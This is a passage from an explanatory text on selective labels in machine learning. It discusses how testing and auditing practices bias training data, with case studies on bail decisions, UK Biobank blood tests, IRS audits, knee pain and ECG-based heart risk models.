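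The comparison also assumes that judges differ in strictness but not in skill. A lenient judge might be unusually good at spotting dangerous people from signs missing from the data. Contraction would then give the algorithm credit for the judge's skill, since the judge has already removed the worst cases. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on people the most lenient judges had released, then using it to predict outcomes for people stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had special skill, the predictions should have been too low, but they were about right at every level of risk.

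A hospital shift team that tests more may also monitor patients more closely or treat them better, and this other care could explain part of the lower death rate among high-risk patients. The lack of a significant benefit for the average patient is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because high-risk patients have the most to gain from any improvement in care.

The results can also guide later decisions only if the mix of cases stays stable. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on cases up to 2012 and tested it on the first months of 2013, the gains were at least as large as before. In case full jails had forced judges to release people, they required the algorithm to match the city's release rate in each three-month period, and the results barely changed. But a few months is a short test, and a change in policing could bring different people to court.

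Random assignment doesn't remove the need for overlap either. If no team ever tests women with nausea for a blocked artery, even the hospital's most thorough shift will have no results for them.

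## Studies that measured everyone regardless of past attention

A research project can test people whom no doctor would have tested. UK Biobank did this when it took blood from participants at enrolment between 2006 and 2010 and measured their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Young, McGovern and colleagues (2022) note in *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay* that neither participants nor their doctors received the results. The tests therefore showed who had high blood sugar without affecting who was later diagnosed.

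Jeong and colleagues compared blood results with medical records for 186,449 participants whose general practice records covered at least the year before enrolment. They counted a condition as recorded if the participant had a diagnosis on file, reported one, or, for diabetes and anaemia, had a relevant prescription. For kidney disease, they required two blood markers to show reduced function.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
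|---|---|---|---|
| People with a blood value in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Share of them with no record at enrolment | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those without a record who got one within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

A lack of testing explains only part of this. Depending on the condition, 85% to 97% of the people without a record had the relevant blood test at their general practice during follow-up. Within a year of a first abnormal result there, 81% of those whose enrolment values were in the range for diabetes had a diagnosis or prescription, compared with 37% for kidney disease and 38% for anaemia.

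The formula S = Y × T assumes that a positive test produces a positive label, but for kidney disease and anaemia it often didn't. If an analyst knows who was tested but takes the outcome from diagnosis codes, people with a positive test but no code look like confirmed negatives. Some of the omissions were probably reasonable, since mild anaemia was recorded less often. When haemoglobin was less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold, 23% of people had a diagnosis recorded within five years, compared with 54% when it was at least 2 g/dL below. But even after a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, only 36% of the still unrecorded kidney cases and 24% of the still unrecorded anaemia cases were recorded within a year.

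### Four labels for the same people

Jeong and colleagues then measured how much these gaps reduced a model's performance. The task was case finding, or choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. They used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, and gave every model the same information about each person's background and use of healthcare in the year before enrolment. The blood results were never inputs. Each model ranked people who had no recorded diagnosis and whose data had not been used to train it, and the researchers checked the enrolment blood results of the top 10%.

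| Training label | Positive if the person had | Diabetes cases per 1,000 tests | Kidney cases | Anaemia cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A record at enrolment | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Combined | A record or a disease-range value | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Later diagnosis | A first record within five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Measured | A disease-range value | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |
| None (random testing) | | 7.5 | 3.7 | 30 |

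The model trained on recorded diagnoses did much better than random testing, but it found 26% fewer diabetes cases, 23% fewer kidney cases and 29% fewer anaemia cases than the model trained on measured values. The gap was larger for more severe anaemia, with 48% fewer cases found among people with haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, so borderline readings can't fully explain it.

Wrong labels account for only part of the difference, because the two models were also trained on different people. The recorded and combined labels covered everyone, including people who already had a diagnosis, while the other two covered only people without one. Comparing the recorded label with the combined one therefore isolates the effect of the labels, and that comparison showed a loss of 8% to 20%. A model trained on everyone can do well by using the prescriptions and check-ups that follow a diagnosis, but these don't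 help find people who have never been diagnosed.

Recorded diagnoses can also refer to illness that has passed. The study's counts imply that about 24,300 participants had a record of anaemia at enrolment, of whom about 2,900, or 12%, had low haemoglobin that day. Many of the others had presumably recovered or been treated. The anaemia label therefore includes many people who were not anaemic at enrolment, in addition to missing most of those who were.

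A person's use of healthcare contains information about illness as well as about attention. Removing the data on healthcare use narrowed the gap between the recorded-label and measured-label models to between 8% and 13%, but mainly because the measured-label model got worse. For anaemia, that model's yield fell from 89.7 to 72.9 cases per 1,000 tests, while the recorded-label model's fell from 67.4 to 65.2.

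Models trained on measured labels also need enough positive cases to learn from. With logistic regression and all the inputs, the kidney model trained on measured values found no more cases than the one trained on records. It had only about 500 positive examples, and its inputs included 512 sparse columns of diagnosis codes. When the researchers removed those columns, the model trained on records again found fewer cases than the one trained on measured values, by 17%.

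### Who the measured labels found

For diabetes, the whole gain came from non-white participants. Among those without a diagnosis, the recorded-label model selected 26% for testing and found 32% of the cases, or about 50 of 157 people. The measured-label model selected 74% and found 89% of the cases, or about 140 people. In both models, about 3% of the non-white participants selected had a diabetes-range value. Among white participants, each model found 18% of the cases.

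*Ethnic differences in prevalence of actionable HbA1c levels in UK Biobank* reports undiagnosed diabetes-range values in 3.6% of South Asian and 3.0% of Black participants, compared with 0.8% of participants overall. Some of the extra cases may come from the test itself, because South Asian and Black people can have a higher HbA1c than white people with the same blood sugar. Measuring everyone removes the effect of unequal attention, but it doesn't correct for a test that works differently across groups.

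Other groups gained too. For anaemia, the share of cases found rose from 25% to 43% among people under 55 and from 12% to 23% among men. But for kidney disease, the share found among people under 55 fell from 12% to 4%, because the measured-label model concentrated on older people. The younger group had only 48 cases, but the result shows that better labels can still worsen detection in a group where the disease is rare.

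### More anaemia diagnoses in poorer and non-white groups

A common assumption is that disadvantaged patients are the ones whose illnesses go unrecorded. For anaemia in UK Biobank, the opposite was true:

| People with anaemia-range haemoglobin | Already on record at enrolment | If not, on record within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 45% | 36% |
| Least deprived fifth | 34% | 25% |
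| Non-white | 57% | 44% |
| White | 36% | 30% |

The disadvantaged groups did not have more severe anaemia. Among people without a record, haemoglobin was typically 0.4 g/dL below the threshold in all four groups, and adjusting for severity barely changed the differences between groups. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease are more common in non-white participants, but removing the codes for these disorders reduced the five-year ethnic difference only from 14 to 11 percentage points.

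Jeong and colleagues can't say why these groups got more diagnoses. The groups may have had more contact with doctors, but the differences remained after adjustment for blood tests in the year before enrolment. The data also can't show that these patients were diagnosed earlier in their illness. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so they may include few of the deprived people who rarely see a doctor.

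The pattern did not hold for diabetes. Non-white participants with no record of diabetes tended to be diagnosed more slowly than otherwise similar white participants, although the difference was no longer clear after adjustment for severity. An analyst who assumed that doctors always overlook the same groups, and raised those groups' estimated risks, would have made the anaemia labels worse.

### Why later diagnoses favoured the wrong anaemia model

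Developers who have no blood tests often judge a model by whether the people it flags later get a diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues could compare that check with the condition itself. These are the AUROCs of the four anaemia models:

| Training label | Scored against haemoglobin at enrolment | Scored against diagnosis within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Combined | 0.678 | 0.648 |
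| Recorded | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Later diagnosis | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The model that does best when judged by later diagnoses does worst when judged by haemoglobin at enrolment, because the two standards identify largely different people. Of the roughly 9,200 participants who first got an anaemia record within five years, only about 15% had low haemoglobin at enrolment. Most of the rest presumably became anaemic later. Of the people who were anaemic but unrecorded at enrolment, 69% still had no record five years later, so most of this group counted as negatives when models were judged by later diagnoses. A clinic that chose its model by later diagnoses would find about a quarter fewer anaemic people than it would with the model it rejected.

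For diabetes, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for measuring everyone's blood sugar. Doctors recorded most cases within five years. Of the people who first got a diabetes record in the year after enrolment, 48% already had diabetes-range blood sugar and another 26% were just below the threshold. Predicting who will be diagnosed with diabetes is therefore much the same task as finding people who have high blood sugar now. A developer can't tell from the diagnoses alone whether a condition is like diabetes or like anaemia in this respect.

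### Testing the correction for missing positives

Jeong and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person's illness was on record, among people with either a record or a disease-range value. Its AUROC was 0.84 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney disease and 0.63 for anaemia. Elkan and Noto's assumption of a constant detection rate therefore failed for all three, because under that assumption nothing about a person could predict whether their illness was on record.

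They then used Elkan and Noto's formula for the chance that someone without a record of the illness has it, but let the detection rate vary with a person's features. This can reverse the order in which a clinic would test two people. Suppose 10% of people like Ann are recorded as ill and doctors detect 80% of cases in that group, while for people like Beth the figures are 3% and 30%. Dividing the recorded rate by the detection rate gives a total risk of 12.5% for Ann and 10% for Beth. But doctors have already found most cases among people like Ann, so if neither woman has a record of the illness, Ann's chance of being ill is 2.8% and Beth's is 7.2%. The clinic should therefore test Beth first.

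The choice of formula also mattered in the real data. With logistic regression, a model trained on recorded anaemia found 56.8 cases per 1,000 tests. Dividing by the detection rate raised this only to 59.2, while the full formula raised it to 74.1, about the same as training directly on measured values (73.3). With gradient boosting, the full formula raised the yield from 67.1 to 80.7, well below the 89.7 from training on measured values. The correction worked similarly well for kidney disease. For diabetes, it helped with logistic regression but made almost no difference with boosting.

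These are best-case results, because the researchers estimated the detection rates from blood tests on everyone in the training data. A hospital with those tests could simply train on them. Jeong and colleagues therefore also tried a more realistic version, in which only a random 10% of the training participants had blood results:

| Logistic regression, cases per 1,000 tests | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
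|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels, no correction | 15.6 | 14.3 | 56.8 |
| Recorded labels, corrected using the 10% | 16.4 | 15.2 | 61.6 |
| Trained directly on the 10% | 16.8 | 14.2 | 66.1 |

Direct training on about 14,000 people with blood results was better than the correction for anaemia and did not differ significantly from it for diabetes or kidney disease, even though the correction combined those results with ten times as many medical records. For kidney disease, direct training did no better than training on the uncorrected records, which is unsurprising because the 14,000 people would have included only about 50 unrecorded cases. The comparison also drew the participants in each training set at random only once, so small differences mean little.

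Studies that measured everyone regardless of past attention still provide some of the most useful evidence on how to repair missing labels, because they don't depend on simulated neglect. If a clinic can afford to test a random sample, it can use the results to train a model for a common condition and to check whether the detection rate varies.

### What a single blood test leaves open

Some participants had a second blood test in 2012–2013, which shows how often a disease-range value lasted. Among those who still had no record of the disease by then, the value was still in the disease range for 70% of people with kidney-range values at enrolment, 43% of those with diabetes-range values and 26% of those with anaemia-range values. The diabetes figure comes from only 23 people. The anaemia figure comes from 452 people and is a strong reason not to treat all 62% of unrecorded cases as missed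 disease. But it probably understates how often anaemia persists, because people whose anaemia lasted were more likely to get a diagnosis and drop out of the comparison.

The study also can't show how much finding these people would help them, since that depends on treatment. Its participants were all UK Biobank volunteers, so people who avoid both doctors and research are missing from these data too.

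### Tax returns chosen at random

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally audits returns that look suspicious, so it doesn't learn how much tax the other filers failed to report. It also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used 71,878 of these random audits to find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The figure is a range because the IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods.

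Most of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. To see whether greater underreporting could explain it, the researchers needed the audit rate among people who underreport by the same amount. For each racial group, that is

The audit rate among people in a group who underreport by a given amount equals the share of the group's audited people who underreport by that amount, multiplied by the group's overall audit rate and divided by the share of everyone in the group who underreports by that amount.

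Researchers can estimate the audit rate among people who underreported by a given amount by dividing the number found in ordinary audits by the total number estimated from random audits. Suppose the IRS audits 300 of a group's 10,000 claimants and finds that 90 of them underreported by about $3,000. If random audits show that 20% of the whole group, or 2,000 people, underreported by that amount, the audit rate among them is 90 in 2,000, or 4.5%. When Elzayn and colleagues did this with real data, Black claimants had the higher audit rate at every level of underreporting.

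They then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population with known outcomes and simulated different ways to choose 1.45% of them for audit, matching the actual rate for claimants.

| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
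| Largest true overclaims of tax credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The racial disparity reverses when the model's target changes. The largest sums owed come from people, disproportionately non-Black, who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit. Wrongly claiming children leads to large credit overclaims and is more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The main audit programme for claimants officially aimed to find people who didn't qualify for credits, and the simulated model with that aim came close to the actual audit rates.

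Prediction errors made the disparity larger. Choosing returns by predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, compared with 1.08 when choosing by true overclaims. Missing records may contribute, because the IRS uses birth certificates to check eligibility, and those of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

A developer with only ordinary audits would have found it very hard to separate these explanations. Random audits show that much of the unequal selection came from the choice to predict one kind of error instead of another, and that it was not simply a response to unequal underreporting. More complete labels for credit overclaims would not have removed the inequality caused by that choice.

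Even random audits can miss hidden income, though mostly among the very rich, and their results would mislead if auditors missed more in one racial group than another. The simulations also leave out some practical constraints. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, so targeting total underreporting would raise costs almost tenfold at the same audit rate, although the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a research project with the IRS, treats audit selection as a compromise between catching underreported tax and keeping a sound estimate of its total across the population.

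### Patients' pain as a label

Researchers can sometimes get a label for everyone by asking them. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, collected X-rays and pain scores for each participant's knees. Radiologists graded the X-rays on a scale that dates from the 1950s and was developed in white British populations. If the scale leaves out something that causes pain in other patients, a model trained on the grades will miss it too.

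Researchers trained a neural network on these X-rays to predict the patient's own pain score instead of the radiologist's grade. They used data from 2,877 people for training and development and from another 1,295 for evaluation. On a 100-point scale, Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, but 6.1 among those with the same network score. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%, which suggests that radiologists were missing visible signs of painful damage.

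Another possible explanation is that the network recognised from the X-rays which patients were Black and predicted more pain for them, without finding anything wrong with their knees. Neural networks do pick up such clues. Dartmouth Health reported that models trained on X-rays from the same collection could predict whether patients avoided beer (AUROC 0.73) or refried beans (AUROC 0.63), though neither habit should be visible in a knee.

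The pain model also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, and its score remained predictive after the researchers adjusted for race and income. This shows that the score is more than a stand-in for race, but it could still partly be one. As a stronger check, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn to associate being Black with more pain. The retrained network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets. The larger figure may be due to signs of damage that are easier to learn from Black patients' knees, or partly to the networks recognizing race.

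The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Pain also depends on stress and other things outside the knee, so a pain score is not a direct measure of joint damage. If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. However, the researchers had no data on whether surgery would relieve those patients' pain.

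## Following up the people who were never tested

Catheterisation, the definitive test for a blocked heart artery, occasionally causes a stroke, so no hospital could give it to every emergency patient. But a hospital can find out what happened later to the patients it didn't test. Evaluation by later events checks whether untested patients who got high scores from a model at the time of the visit went on to have more heart attacks or deaths than those who got low scores. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used such events to judge doctors. The same events can also show whether a model that works on tested patients works on untested ones.

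### How far testing can distort a model's score

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that predicted each patient's risk exactly. They then hid some of the outcomes and measured the model's performance on the rest.

| Whose outcomes the evaluator sees | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.84 | 0.75 |
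| Mostly patients with a predicted risk near 50% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mostly patients with a very high or very low predicted risk | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All the healthy patients and half of the ill | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All the ill patients and half of the healthy | 0.84 | 0.86 |

A perfect model can look mediocre or excellent, depending on which patients doctors tested. If a random half of the ill patients are missing from the data, the AUROC doesn't change, because it compares ill people with healthy people and the remaining ill people are still typical. But a perfectly calibrated model will appear to overestimate the risk. When testing depends only on what the model can see, calibration stays correct but the AUROC can change. Corbin and colleagues recovered the true figures every time by weighting the tested patients by the inverse of their testing probability, but they used the exact probabilities,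 which a hospital would have to estimate.

A model in use can also distort its own evaluation. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether a blood test (haematocrit, troponin or sodium) would come back abnormal. They simulated an alert that tells doctors not to order a test whose result the model can easily predict. If doctors comply, only the hard cases still produce results. The AUROC on those cases was up to 20% lower than the true one, so a team monitoring the model might discard it even though it was working as intended.

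Their remedy is to withhold a random 5% of the alerts and count each result obtained that way 20 times. If a doctor ignores an alert and orders the test anyway, the analyst leaves out the result, since the doctor may have had reasons that nobody recorded. In the simulation this recovered the true AUROC, though the estimate was noisier when the system withheld fewer alerts. This kind of exploration adds little burden, because withholding an alert only lets through a test that a doctor already wanted. Researchers wouldn't choose patients for catheterisation at random, so they turn to later events instead.

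### Heart models that ranked untested patients backwards

Schubert and colleagues started with three neural networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of ECGs. They adapted each one to predict which patients at a US emergency department would have a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Doctors decide on those treatments only after catheterisation, so the training data came from the 2,437 visits that led to a catheterisation. The team then applied the models to 65,854 visits that led to neither a catheterisation nor a stress test, and looked for major cardiac events in the next 30 days, including heart attacks, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths.

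| Network | AUROC for stent or bypass, catheterised patients | AUROC for major events, untested patients | AUROC for death, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All three networks ranked untested patients worse than chance, so a hospital that used ECGFlow to decide which untested patients to call back would have done better to reverse the ranking.

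### Why a ranking can reverse

The explanation that Schubert and colleagues propose starts with disease that leaves no trace on an ECG. Doctors still find some of it, because they notice chest pain or an abnormal blood test. Let U be 1 for a person with such hidden disease. By Bayes' rule, among people with the same tracing X,

odds of U among the tested = odds of U among everyone × P(T = 1 | U = 1, X) / P(T = 1 | U = 0, X).

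The same formula holds for the untested, using the probabilities of *not* being tested. Suppose 10% of people with a normal tracing have hidden disease, and doctors test 80% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it. The odds of disease are 1 to 9 among everyone with a normal tracing. Among the tested, the odds are eight times as high, or 8 to 9, so 47% have the disease. Among the untested, the odds are 1/9 × 0.2/0.9, so 2.4% have it.

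The example also includes people with an abnormal tracing. Hidden disease is just as common among them, but many also have disease that shows on the tracing. Doctors treat an abnormal tracing as a reason to test, and they send 80% of these people for testing, whatever their symptoms.

| Per 1,000 people | Normal tracing | Abnormal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden disease | 100 | 100 |
| Disease of a kind that usually shows | 20 | 300 |
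| Tested | 170 | 800 |
| Ill among the tested | 82 (48%) | 320 (40%) |
| Ill among the untested | 38 of 830 (4.6%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients ranks a normal tracing as riskier than an abnormal one. But among people not yet tested, who would benefit most from screening, an abnormal tracing carries almost nine times the risk of a normal one. In the population as a whole, ECG results are unrelated to hidden disease. They are related among tested patients because people with normal tracings usually needed some other warning sign to get a test. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. The risk ranking reverses when the excess of hidden disease among tested patients with normal tracings (47% against 10%) outweighs the excess of visible disease among those with abnormal ones.

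In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues varied how selective the testing was. The risk of visible disease rose from 5% to 35% along a scale of tracings from 0 to 1. Hidden disease was unrelated to the tracing and made up 70% of all cases. It usually came with a symptom that doctors could see but that was not available to the model. They calculated the ideal scores for tested patients directly from the known probabilities, which avoided estimation error.

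With random testing, the ideal score ranked untested people better than chance. As doctors relied more on the symptom, the AUROC among the untested at first rose slightly, because testing removed from that group many of the cases no ECG could reveal. It then dropped below 0.5 a little over halfway to fully targeted testing and ended at 0.38. Under fully targeted testing, the AUROC fell below 0.5 once hidden disease made up roughly 35% to 40% of cases. A score for visible disease alone stayed above chance throughout.

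### Why weighting on the model's inputs did not help

An analyst who knows only the tracing has to give every tested person with a normal tracing the same weight. Weighting makes these people count for more in training, but it doesn't change the share who are ill (82 of 170), so a flexible model still learns a risk of 48% for normal tracings. In the simulation, the AUROC among untested people was 0.378 with or without weights.

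Weighting does work if the weights take the symptom into account. Suppose that in the example the hidden disease always causes chest pain, nobody else has chest pain, and the records mention it. Among people with a normal tracing and chest pain, doctors tested 80 and left 20 untested, so each tested person counts as 0.25. Among those with a normal tracing and no chest pain, they tested 90 and left 810 untested, so each tested person counts as 9. The 82 ill people who were tested then count as 38, and all 170 tested people count as 830, which are exactly the numbers in the untested group. Schubert and colleagues used the true testing probabilities in this way and raised the AUROC to 0.638, although the model's only input was still the tracing. An analyst working with real data could do this only with a record of everything that prompted the tests.

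### Choosing a target that the input can show

Schubert and colleagues also tried changing what the model learns to predict. They used about 18,000 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the data had their coronary arteries examined. In these records, "acute coronary syndrome" covers three diagnoses: a heart attack with a characteristic pattern on the ECG (STEMI), a heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI), and unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but a blood test finds no muscle damage. An ECG can be normal in unstable angina. The researchers trained separate models for each diagnosis, for the umbrella term, and for heart attacks with an acutely blocked artery, then applied all of them to the US emergency patients.

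| Target in training | AUROC for that target, Chongqing | AUROC for major events, catheterised US patients | AUROC for major events, untested US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

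Among untested patients, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring tenth of the blocked-artery model to 30.5% in the highest. For the unstable angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. The umbrella model was close to useless overall, with high event rates at both ends of its scale, as if it had learned both patterns at once.

This fits the theory, but the unstable angina result may have a simpler cause. In the Chongqing data, each case of acute coronary syndrome has exactly one of the three diagnoses. All 2,135 heart-attack tracings in the training set were therefore negative examples for the unstable angina model, making up 23% of its negatives, and training pushed the model to score them low. Three-quarters of the major events among untested US patients came with raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A model that had learned to score heart attacks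 low would rank such patients backwards even if doctors had chosen whom to test at random. The unstable angina model also ranked catheterised patients backwards, at 0.402, so the move to untested patients can explain only part of the 0.310.

The NSTEMI result is also hard to explain. Schubert and colleagues had named NSTEMI in advance as a condition that an ECG might not show well, yet the NSTEMI model held up almost as well as the STEMI one. The ECG may show more of NSTEMI than they expected, or any model of heart attacks may do well when the later events are largely heart attacks.

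The evidence from the three networks trained in the emergency department has a different weakness, because the outcome changed along with the patients. A patient whose tracing is typical of heart failure, for instance, might be less likely to get a stent but more likely to die. Scoring those networks on major events among catheterised patients would separate the two changes, but Schubert and colleagues did that only for the Chongqing models. Still, the results show that a good score among catheterised patients is weak evidence of how well a model ranks untested patients. Hidden disease is a plausible reason, and the simulation shows that it would be sufficient, but the hospital data don't establish that it was the cause.

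The advice about targets is still sensible. Schubert and colleagues suggest that breast cancer may pose the same problem. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form, often appears on a mammogram as specks of calcium, while invasive lobular carcinoma may not appear, so that it has to be found another way. If a model is trained only on mammograms and every biopsy-confirmed cancer counts as a positive, its target would combine the two.

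A narrower target requires labels that distinguish the kinds of disease. In the simulation, training on the narrower target of visible disease gave the same AUROC as ideal weighting, 0.638, but less accurate probabilities, because the model left hidden cases out of its estimates. The model also cannot find those cases. In the example above, 20 untested people with a normal tracing have hidden disease, and finding them would take symptoms or blood tests.

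### From later events to missed disease

A later event is an imperfect sign that doctors missed something. Some people with missed disease come to no harm within a month, and some people without it die of something else. For any group of untested patients,

event rate = background rate + share with missed disease × chance that missed disease causes an event in time.

Estimating the share of a group with missed blockages from its event rate requires knowing the background event rate and the chance that a missed blockage causes an event. Suppose 3% of a group have an event and 1% would have had one anyway. If a fifth of missed blockages cause an event within 30 days, 10% of the group had a missed blockage. If two-fifths do, 5% had one. In the appendix to *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) explain that they knew neither the background rate nor the chance of an event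 after a missed blockage. They therefore compared the total event rate with the 2% limit in clinical guidelines, which already includes background events. Their own cost-effectiveness standard implied a limit of about 3.2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from 2%.

The unknown quantities matter less when comparing models, provided they are the same for everyone. They rarely are, because frail people have a higher background rate of events, and a model can do well on later events by predicting frailty. This could matter in the ECG study, where a major event followed 12.7% of untested visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a rate of 1.1% among untested patients with no apparent reason to avoid treatment. The two studies selected patients differently, but the gap suggests that many of the events in the ECG study had causes other than a missed blockage.

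Researchers can estimate the background rate by working backwards. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* starts with patients who had a stroke, looks at their earlier emergency visits, and compares the symptoms at those visits with those expected by chance. For example, if dizziness appears far more often than expected, the excess suggests that doctors missed strokes. According to the study, simply counting return visits is a poor guide to errors.

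Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked separately at patients who had no ECG during the visit, because their doctors were unlikely to have suspected a heart problem and then decided against a test. In the highest of five risk groups, 4.2% of these patients had an event, compared with 5.9% of all untested patients in that group. Both figures are above the limit, although the first has a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

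### Events that nobody records

The medical system that missed the disease also records the later events. Mullainathan and Obermeyer worried that billing codes would exaggerate heart attacks, because hospitals earn more for serious diagnoses, so they also required a raised troponin. Other errors make the count too low. The data may leave out heart attacks treated at other hospitals, one of which was only two blocks away, and deaths of patients without a Social Security number. Heart failure that develops years later isn't counted. For these reasons, they treat the number of events as a lower bound.

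In national data on 4.2 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted as undertested only those high-risk patients who went on to have an event. The number of these patients was equal to 17.9% of the number of tests doctors had ordered. This estimate is less conservative than they suggest, because some of those patients would have had an event without any blockage, and insurance claims contain no troponin results to check the diagnoses.

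Many heart attacks are never recorded as heart attacks. According to *Electrocardiographic criteria for silent myocardial infarction*, between a third and nearly half of those that researchers detect in long-term studies are silent or unrecognised. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), an international consensus document, reports that systematic heart imaging finds unrecognised heart attacks in about a fifth of people over 70, though most are small. Some of these people saw a doctor at the time and left without a diagnosis. *Challenges of Ascertaining National Trends in the Incidence of Coronary Heart Disease* gives estimates of the unrecognised share from 4.3% to 44%, and attributes part of that range to differences in participants' age and sex.

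If doctors miss a larger share of heart attacks in one group than in another, follow-up reproduces the original bias, and an accurate model will seem to exaggerate risk most in that group. Later diagnoses in UK Biobank had already made the wrong anaemia model look better. Death is much harder to overlook, although it is a less specific sign of heart disease. The three networks in the ECG study ranked untested patients backwards for death as well as for major events, so uneven recording of heart attacks is unlikely to explain that result.

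Corbin and colleagues point out that a hospital also may not know whether a patient who never returned was alive a year later, unless someone links its records to a death register. Dropping those patients from the evaluation would create another selective labels problem.

### Follow-up as a substitute for the test

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have long used follow-up for patients who cannot have the definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal scan. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the lung arteries. The researchers counted the other 74 as having had no clot if no sign of one appeared during follow-up. When positive scans are checked with a better test than negative scans, the scan's sensitivity and specificity can both look higher than they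 are. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* adds that the bias from mixing two standards can go in either direction.

Follow-up sometimes finds disease that the definitive test would have missed. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* discusses a study of children with possible inflammatory bowel disease, in which those at low risk were followed for a year because an endoscopy would have been unethical. A child whose disease was too mild to show at first might get worse during the year and be diagnosed. The follow-up could also miss a child whose symptoms stayed mild.

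Treatment makes later events even harder to interpret. A stent may prevent the heart attack that would have confirmed a model's warning, so event rates in catheterised and untested patients don't measure the same thing, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge. Untested patients may also be treated. If doctors prescribe aspirin and arrange an early check-up for people with worrying tracings, some of the model's correct warnings will look like false alarms. Once a hospital acts on the model's scores, flagged patients are the most likely to get help, so the model may appear to be getting worse even if it is saving lives.

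## Asking experts and annotators for the missing labels

Later events can't show whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released, or whether a patient would have woken up if doctors had not withdrawn life support. The best evidence here may be the judgement of people who know the field. Sometimes that judgement is already on record because an expert made a decision about the case. Researchers can also ask experts or paid annotators for new labels. Either way, a model trained on the labels will learn the labellers' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

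### Decisions that most experts would make

The 2018 study of child-welfare calls filled in some missing outcomes with the call workers' verdicts, in cases where nearly all workers seemed to agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this method and also uses it when the predicted outcome leaves out some relevant risks. Allegheny County's model predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home, but a child can be in danger without needing to be removed. The workers' decisions may reflect that danger.

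1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded features.
2. Select the cases in which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%.
3. Drop those in which its confidence depends on one expert or very few.
4. Use the expert's decision as the label in the cases that remain and the recorded outcome everywhere else, then train the final model.

The third step is necessary because the records usually contain one expert's decision per case, and different experts see different cases. If one night-shift worker handles almost all calls about a certain problem and always screens them out, the first model will predict that decision confidently, even though it reflects only one person's habit. An influence function estimates how much a prediction would change if that worker's decisions counted slightly more in training. De-Arteaga and colleagues keep a case if changing any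 single worker's weight would barely change the prediction, or if the influence is spread over several workers and mostly pushes the prediction in the same direction.

They prove that the new labels are closer to the real goal on average if, in the selected cases, the experts' decisions match that goal better than the recorded outcomes do. That condition is close to assuming the conclusion, and no one can check from the records whether it is true.

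### When every expert has the same bias

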